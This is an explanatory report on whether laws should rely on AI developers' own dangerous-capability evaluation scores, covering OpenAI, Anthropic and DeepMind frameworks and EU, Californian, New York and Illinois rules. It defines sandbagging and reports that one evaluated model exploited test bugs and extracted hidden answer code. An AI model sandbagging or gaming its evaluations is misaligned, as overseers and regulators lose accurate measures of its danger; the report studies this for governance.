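# Using AI Developers' Own Capability Evaluation Scores to Trigger Legal Requirements

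## Capability evaluations, release decisions and legal triggers

Companies that build the largest AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. The tests mainly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. When a model scores high enough, the company may add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or hold it back. This began as a private practice in which the company chose the tests, ran them and decided what the results meant. Governments have since begun to regulate the same models, and a legislature that wants stricter rules for the more dangerous ones needs a way to identify them. It can use the company's own test results, have a public body run a test, or use a cruder measure, such as the amount of computation used in training.

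Attaching legal duties to a company's own evaluation results affects the tests themselves, because it gives the company a reason to want low scores. A company that uses the results only for its own planning wants them to be accurate, at least up to a point. It is unclear how much the incentive to score low matters in practice, and what regulators gain in exchange for creating it.

### From a test to a release decision

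A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Some are automated question sets that take little time to run. Others take longer, such as "uplift studies", in which novices attempt part of a dangerous task (or a harmless stand-in for it), some with the model and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. The slower tests can give better evidence about real risk, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A test's score is its measured result, such as the share of tasks the model solved.

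A score depends partly on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task when given a plain question but succeed with software tools, more attempts or some further training. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, testers use the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even so, the policy treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do when others use it. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers missed it, or that the model underperformed on purpose. Deliberate underperformance, whether by the model itself or arranged by its developer, is called sandbagging.

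Before a developer can act on evaluation scores, it must decide what level of capability requires extra safeguards. That level is called a capability threshold, and the published policy that links thresholds to safeguards and release decisions is called a safety framework. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts should agree on the threshold while they design the test, because disagreeing then does far less damage than disagreeing over a finished result. A test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a reckless release, while one that is too strict needlessly holds back a useful model, and people may stop trusting it by the time a real danger appears.

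OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is at "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model is at "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general instruction. The framework then calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

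In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on the new set and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both. Opening an HTML file was enough for its browser attack to run commands on the host computer.

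OpenAI concluded from all this that Astra met the threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its protections, and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on September 3.

The perfect score could not establish that the model had reached the threshold, because ExploitBench uses known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. Someone had to judge the scores, the new test and the experts' findings together. The formal conclusion they reach is the determination. OpenAI sets score levels in advance, which it calls "indicative thresholds", but meeting one only indicates that a model may have reached a capability threshold. According to the framework, the determination itself "reflects holistic judgment".

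Other developers leave a similar gap between numerical scores and verbal descriptions of capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of the thresholds in a since-replaced version of Anthropic's policy had a precise quantitative definition, and that Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure even that one. A company can tolerate this gap in its own policy and may even benefit from it, but a legislator has to decide whether to base legal requirements on the scores or the descriptions.

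### The parts of a legal requirement

Any legal requirement on AI models needs a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. It also needs a duty, which may be light (send the regulator a report) or heavy (run more tests, add safeguards, delay the release or withhold the model). It needs a body to check whether the trigger has occurred, and a penalty for ignoring the duty or misreporting the facts, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model. A company's safety framework already has triggers, duties and a body that checks the triggers, all inside the company, but it has no penalty that an outsider can impose.

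A law can use a capability evaluation as the trigger for a requirement or as the requirement itself. In the EU's AI Act, the main numerical trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act therefore requires evaluation after the trigger is met, and a developer cannot escape the presumption just because its model scores low on a cyber test.

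In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose using training compute to select models for scrutiny, because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Performing 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 Nvidia A100 chips running at their rated speed. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, however, so they would leave more precise measures, such as capability evaluations, to help decide which safeguards each model needs.

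Lawmakers have mostly used triggers that are easy to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists computing power, revenue and spending as the more common choices in regulation. All three describe a developer or its training run, and a firm can determine them without testing what its model can do.

How burdensome a legal requirement is matters as much as the choice of trigger. Few companies will try to stay below a threshold if crossing it only means filing one more form. But if crossing it means a six-month delay, a model just above the threshold costs its developer far more than a nearly identical model just below it. Economists call such a sudden jump in cost a notch.

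### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a proxy for the harm a government wants to prevent. That harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and on the state of society's defences. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries already use risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

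| Type of threshold | What it measures | Example | Role proposed by Koessler and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Operations used in training | 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act | First filter, to select models for scrutiny |
| Capability | What the model can do | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems | Main trigger for extra safeguards |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | In US aviation, at most one failure that prevents safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours | Ideal in theory, too unreliable so far to decide alone |

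The case for risk thresholds is that they limit the right quantity, risk itself, and allow a common standard across dangers. A company could hold cyber and biological risks to the same expected number of deaths, whereas two capability thresholds may allow quite different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. But risk from AI is hard to estimate, because nobody has decades of accident records for it, as engineers do for aircraft. Koessler and colleagues recommend as a compromise that companies state how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push a model past that level, and then base their decisions mainly on those capabilities. They add that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level.

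In June 2024 they also wrote that regulators "have yet to make use of capability thresholds". Since then, California and the EU have adopted rules on developers' safety practices. The legislative debate has also come to include risk. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported on a confidential draft proposal from Anthropic, obtained by Politico, that would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anyone applying such a rule would still have to forecast harm from test results.

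### One model, just above the line

Suppose a developer has a cyber test of 100 tasks and has decided in advance that a model that solves 60 or more may have reached the developer's cyber threshold. Its new model solves 62.

That margin is thin. If the tasks are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 to 72, so a fresh set of tasks could easily put the score on the other side of the line. Better tools might raise it to 70. The developer has to decide what to make of the 62. The central question is how attaching legal consequences to the score changes that decision, the testing before it and the design of the next model. No study appears to have measured this directly for AI. The nearest evidence comes from current laws, developers' conduct, economic models, and banks and car makers, whose regulators have faced the problem for much longer.

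Suppose first that only the developer uses the score. Its safety staff may order more tests, conclude that the threshold has been reached and add safeguards, or decide that the 62 solved tasks were the easy ones and release the model as it is. The developer faces commercial pressure even in this case, since safeguards take time and annoy customers, and Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. But the company can also change its own rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as its models grew more capable.

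A law could also use the score, by requiring any developer whose model solves 60 or more of the tasks to notify a regulator and wait for approval before release. The result would then be a shared score, used for both the company's release decision and the legal trigger. The regulator would benefit from a test that the company had its own reasons to build and run. But each choice about prompts, tools, the number of attempts and when to stop testing could now alter the company's legal position. The law could instead attach the duty to the company's determination, requiring notice only if the company concludes that the model has reached the threshold. A company whose model scored 62 could then still conclude that it had not reached the threshold, and the regulator would have to decide whether to believe the reasoning.

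Under the remaining arrangement, the developer keeps its own test and the regulator uses a separate one, which it runs itself or specifies for others to run. The model might score 55 on the official test and trigger no legal requirements, while the company's own policy still calls for safeguards. Or it might score 66 on the official test and trigger the requirements after scoring only 58 on the company's test. The two tests can disagree even if both are good. Gekker and colleagues stress that the decision a test is meant to inform affects every part of its design. For example, an official worried about attacks on infrastructure in one state can ignore nuclear plants if the state has none, but a company that sells worldwide presumably cannot.

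A regulator can also base the trigger on its own measure, such as compute, instead of capability. The hypothetical model may then have fallen under the law before anyone ran the cyber test, in which case its score of 62 would create no new duty. Some companies already use separate frameworks for legal compliance and for their own risk assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with Californian and EU rules and depends on legal compute thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework does not use those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently.

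The industry's latest proposals do not settle the choice between these arrangements. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive listed testing and auditing among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei wants government-approved tests and outside audits that could block an unsafe model. That is closer to a separate test, though much would depend on who ran it.

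OpenAI responded within hours with a plan for common capability thresholds across the industry. The thresholds would be measured partly by perplexity, an index of how well a model predicts the next stretch of text, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. If a legislature wrote those thresholds into law and accepted each company's own figures, it would create a shared score. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how the limits would be enforced or what part governments would play, and that outsiders could not verify its published perplexity figures because they came from internal code.

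## How developers turn test results into release decisions

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cyber capability, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, explains how the company got from its test results to that decision. OpenAI's staff could reasonably have chosen differently at almost every step.

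### Choosing the dangers and the tests

Developers start with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to severe harm. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets capability thresholds only where there is a plausible route to such harm, tests can measure the capability, the danger is new compared with older tools, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently qualify.

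OpenAI has no capability thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons. It moved them to a list of topics for further research in April 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. A law that relied on OpenAI's thresholds would therefore have none for nuclear weapons, even if the government considered them a priority.

OpenAI also decides which models to test. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release to the public. It covers minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) only if their capabilities have grown unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

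To choose cyber tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI looked at past attacks that had caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced ways to exploit flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. To test the first skill, OpenAI used professional "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve hidden text. For the second, it used its own Cyber Range, a simulated network. For the third, it used CVE-Bench, a public test of finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications.

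These tests are all proxies for the danger in the threat model, and OpenAI acknowledges their limits. Capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The Cyber Range has no defenders who might notice an intruder and lacks the clutter of a network that people have used for years.

A developer can also replace its proxies. OpenAI used to run three tests for the design of new biological agents, one of the bottlenecks to the highest level of biological capability. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when OpenAI assessed Astra it replaced two of them with three new ones, which it considered more informative and closer to the real threat. Astra fell below the Critical line on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI may well have improved its testing, and it reported results on the old tests one last time. But anyone checking whether the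 standard has become stricter or looser must now compare two different sets of tests.

### Getting a score

Once the developer has chosen its tests, the score depends on how it runs them. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If it gets twelve independent attempts and only one has to succeed, its chance of solving the task rises to 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

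OpenAI scored GPT-5.3-Codex in two ways. On the capture-the-flag challenges, it measured success within 12 attempts to find the most the model could do. On CVE-Bench, it scored single attempts, averaged over three runs, to measure consistency. Both choices suit their purpose, but a regulator who saw only the two percentages could easily misread them.

OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because it had trouble getting the other six to work on its systems. It gave the model a general description of the task without identifying the flaw, and it withheld the applications' source code. Both of these choices made the test harder and closer to what a real attacker faces.

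A model trained to decline dangerous requests may do badly on a biology test because it won't answer, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it compares a biology score with a threshold. On one such test, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so on 0.1%. If both models got 60% of the remaining questions right, they would score about 42% and 60% with refusals counted as wrong, but 72% and 60% with refusals counted as correct, which reverses their order. Counting refusals as correct guards against underestimating a model, but it also means that safety training can make a model appear more dangerous. OpenAI thinks this effect accounts for most of the large jumps that Astra made on some of its biology tests.

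Scoring rules can matter even more when a model cheats. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR reports results as a "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of a task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

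| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

None of these rules is clearly right, because a model's cheating on a task doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. For some dangers, the cheating is evidence too, because extracting hidden code takes some of a hacker's skills.

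If a law imposed extra duties above a time horizon of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's standard rule for counting cheating and above it under the other two. The intervals for the first two estimates also include 24 hours. A legislature would have to specify how to count cheating, and probably also how to word the tasks, since METR believes prompts and instructions affect how often models cheat.

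METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This kind of judgement can work when a measurement fails, but it is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI had supplied the other scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

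### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI sets numerical indicative thresholds for individual tests. For example, its biology test TroubleshootingBench asks three questions about errors in each of 52 laboratory procedures. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. The threshold depends on the percentile chosen, and with only twelve experts, one or two people's scores can shift it.

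The capability thresholds are defined in words. OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" and Critical capabilities as those that present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". It then describes both levels for each area.

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once connected to the right equipment. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research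 scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.

None of OpenAI's six thresholds includes a test score. The only numerical criterion is the one-fifth figure, which measures the pace of the company's research. OpenAI calls this figure a lagging indicator, and could confirm that it had been reached only after months of very fast progress.

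In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, below its main Critical Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, the new levels trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation when risks become "significant, but before they reach" a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its assessments as holistic, and they include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", so the company has to judge both what the model can do and whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

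Anthropic's policy was originally more mechanical. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version defined levels of capability and attached a package of required protections, called an AI Safety Level, to each. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the protections in place in time. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has main sections on a safety roadmap and on Risk Reports, with procedures for outside review of those reports, and puts its notes on AI Safety Levels in an appendix. The new structure appears to give more weight to a written case about overall risk.

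These differences matter for any law that refers to "the developer's own thresholds". A Tracked Capability Level at Google DeepMind and a High level at OpenAI both sit below a critical level, but they may not describe equally dangerous models. Such a law could therefore impose duties on the two companies at quite different levels of danger.

### From the score to the determination

OpenAI's staff compile the scores, with any concerns about how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. If the automated test scores are below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold without asking for more evidence.

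GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass all three cyber tests. Because the tests have limitations, OpenAI considers passing them "necessary but not sufficient" to show that a model has High cyber capability. It treated the model as High anyway because it could no longer rule out that possibility.

GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on capture-the-flag and scored slightly higher on CVE-Bench, which tests consistency (90% versus 87%). OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex out of the High category because it was not consistent enough. Each of the 34 CVE-Bench challenges is worth 2.9 percentage points, so the two models differed by about one challenge. If CVE-Bench was the deciding test, that difference put GPT-5.3-Codex into High, which requires much stronger safeguards.

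The outcome also depended on how OpenAI treats uncertainty. A company with the same scores that applied the High label only after proof could have released the model as an ordinary one. OpenAI is cautious with models that pass all three tests but rather lenient with a model that does poorly on one. Because it considers a pass on every test necessary for the High label, one low score can be enough to keep a model out of that category, even if the test is at fault.

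OpenAI reached its determination for Astra in two stages. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It made the firm determination on September 1, after the harder tests and expert attacks on real software.

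A law that applied only after a formal determination would have had no effect on Astra for those 25 days, even though OpenAI already considered the danger serious enough to interrupt its own work. The law could also cover "cannot rule out" findings, but lawmakers would then need to specify how much doubt is enough to trigger it, since testing can never entirely rule out a capability.

OpenAI treated Astra's biological abilities as High only as a precaution, whereas its other positive finding for the model was firm. Three of the four biological tests for High came out above their indicative thresholds, but OpenAI suspected that two of the tests had become saturated, meaning that models now do so well on them that the results are no longer very informative. It added that further laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion. It placed Astra below High in self-improvement.

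Anthropic also concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, one of its 2026 models, had reached CB-1, a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not the more demanding CB-2. A finding that a model has not reached a threshold matters as much to a regulator as a finding that it has, because it exempts the developer from the stricter safeguards.

### From the determination to release

A determination sets the standard of safeguards OpenAI needs, and the company must then decide whether its safeguards meet that standard. Its staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work and the risk that remains. The report must cover both malicious users and a model that causes harm on its own. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no figure for how much is sufficient.

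OpenAI based its decision to release Astra partly on tests that tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitoring, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing required at about 20%. OpenAI judged the combined protections adequate and released Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted, two days after announcing that the model was Critical. A law banning the release of any model determined to be Critical would therefore have been much stricter than OpenAI's own policy.

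OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, although the company's board can reverse the decision. By November 2026 the company required a safety review before a model could move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the advisory group "may" review the determinations at each stage.

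Competitors' releases can also affect the decision. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. The same test results could therefore lead to different safeguards, depending on what other companies have released.

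### What a law could adopt

A legislature that wants to build on this process can attach duties to the raw score, to the capability threshold or to the determination.

A raw score would give the regulator a number and a date, and the regulator could check the number by rerunning the test, without needing to ask what the company believed. If a law had required notice from any developer whose model passed OpenAI's three cyber tests, GPT-5.3-Codex would have met the condition regardless of what the Safety Advisory Group decided. But the law would have to specify the test version, the tools, the number of attempts, and how to treat refusals and cheating, or leave those choices to the company.

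Tests also go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test cannot show that a later model is more dangerous. Someone would need the authority to replace the test in the law as fast as companies replace their own, and legislatures rarely act that quickly.

If a law adopted the threshold instead, it would describe the dangerous capability in words, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. This description is closer to the harm the government wants to prevent, and it can stay the same while the tests change. It would also hold every developer to the same standard. Most importantly, a regulator with the power to apply the wording itself could disagree with the company. For example, it might decide that a model was dangerous even though it had narrowly missed one of three tests.

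The drawback is uncertainty, because developers, regulators and eventually courts would have to agree on what counts as "meaningful" assistance to a novice, or how many systems are "many". The regulator would also need access to the evidence and experts who could assess it. METR relied partly on scores that OpenAI had chosen to share, and a regulator without the power to demand scores would likewise depend on what developers chose to share.

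The developer's determination is the easiest of the three to apply, because the developer has already made it. It can reflect expert findings, doubts about a test and evidence that no single score captures. A law that accepted precautionary findings would have covered GPT-5.3-Codex months before OpenAI had a model that it was willing to call Critical. However, the regulator would depend on the judgement of the companies it regulates. Two developers with identical results could have different legal duties because one treats doubt as a reason for caution and the other waits for proof, and the more cautious developer would have the heavier duties. To correct for that, the regulator would need to see the reasoning behind both positive and negative determinations, including the scores of models that developers had decided were not dangerous enough to report.

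## How current laws use developers' evaluation results

The EU and three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and none of these laws attaches a duty to the score on a named test. They apply to models and developers mainly on the basis of size, measured by training compute and, in the state laws, also by revenue. They leave developers to set their own thresholds, test their models against them and act on the results. A developer's evaluation results therefore barely affect whether these laws apply to it, but they can greatly affect what it must do to comply.

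### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve.

Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to meet that standard. Recital 111, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations for capability. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving work out of the main training run.

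Test results can still affect coverage in two ways. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmarks and capability evaluations as well as training data, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A high score could therefore help bring a smaller model under the Act. Article 52 also allows a provider whose model exceeds the threshold to argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Low scores would presumably be part of that argument. The Commission makes both decisions, and neither depends on a single number.

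Capability tests may become more important under the EU AI Act. Under Recital 111, benchmarks and other indicators of capability should supplement the compute threshold, provided that they are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. The Commission can add them through secondary legislation. If it set a threshold score on a benchmark and accepted providers' own results, the same self-reported score would trigger legal requirements for every provider.

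Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the main duties for models with systemic risk. It requires providers to evaluate these models using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The Commission can also run its own evaluations. Article 55 doesn't specify how capable a model must be before the provider must add a particular safeguard or withhold the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

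### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

A Code of Practice supplies much of what Article 55 leaves out. Providers can follow the Code or show another way that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the Code must write a Safety and Security Framework, which includes criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's plain-language summary, *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these criteria must include quantifiable risk tiers, at least one of which the provider's model has not yet reached. The provider can define the tiers by capability, a model's behavioural tendencies, estimated risk or another measure. The provider must also forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

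The provider may continue development or release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or may soon become so, the provider must take corrective action and then assess them again. Corrective action can include restricting the model's use, adding protections or withdrawing the model from the market.

Signatories must also build in safety margins, because a model may gain abilities after the assessment, the tests may not have brought out its full ability, and users may find ways around the safeguards. Suppose the developer in the earlier example set a tier boundary at 60 tasks out of 100 and thought that better elicitation could add ten points. A model that solved 52 tasks would count as reaching the tier. The margin protects against honest errors in the score, but the developer also chooses the boundary and could offset a large margin by setting the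 boundary higher.

The Code comes closer to using a shared score than any other arrangement now in force. The same evaluation informs the provider's release decision and determines whether release would break a commitment it has made to the EU. However, the provider chooses the test and the threshold.

The Commission's AI Office gets a good deal of information it can use to check those choices. A signatory must give the AI Office complete, unredacted access to its framework within five business days of finalising it, and must submit a report on each model before release. After release, signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety restrictions. These evaluators could then discover that a low score resulted from weak testing. If the assumptions behind the original decision no longer hold, the signatory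 must repeat the full assessment.

The requirement for quantifiable tiers doesn't fit easily with some companies' policies. OpenAI, for example, defines its capability thresholds without test scores. A provider could add numbers to its existing descriptions or, as OpenAI has done, write a second framework for compliance. If the two frameworks set different thresholds, the one written for the regulator is presumably the one that counts legally, even if the company uses the other to decide what to release.

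### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis by a California Assembly committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, but SB 53 also selects models by size.

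California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is ten times the EU's figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the EU's presumption but fall outside California's law. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information and report serious incidents, but they don't have to publish a safety framework. If one of them built a very dangerous model, the state would have no company-set thresholds to enforce under SB 53.

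A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses risk thresholds and applies safeguards. A California Assembly committee made this requirement more specific by amending the bill to require capability thresholds. The law doesn't set the thresholds, but it aims for greater transparency in how developers define and assess them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

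SB 53 defines the harm that the thresholds should help to prevent. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law without reaching a threshold designed around OpenAI's definition. The company has to work out what level of capability corresponds to the legal definition, and SB 53 provides no test for checking its answer.

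Developers must disclose some evaluation results whether the scores are high or low. A large developer must publish a report summarising its safety assessments before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, but may leave out the prompts, tools and scoring rules that produced a result.

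Developers must also follow the commitments in their published frameworks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking those commitments, failing to publish or report, or making materially false statements about compliance. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share.

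The approach relies heavily on companies' expertise. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) explain that the law trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments help explain why legislators left the thresholds to companies. The success of this approach depends on whether officials can get enough evidence to challenge a company's conclusions.

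New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same pattern after amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Its main duties also apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins says it is substantially modelled on the other two states' laws, which also require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers operate their models in all three states.

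From January 1, 2028, Illinois will explicitly require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can still raise its own thresholds, but according to the National Law Review, it must disclose and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and must assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the Act. The audit could reveal that a developer skipped a test or ignored the result. It may be less useful for judging whether the developer chose the right test, since a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

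The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protects a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances. It would probably protect a developer that reports a low score after careful but unsuccessful elicitation. The harder case is a developer that stopped testing early because it liked the result, since the state would have to show that the developer's claim about the model was unreasonable.

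### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

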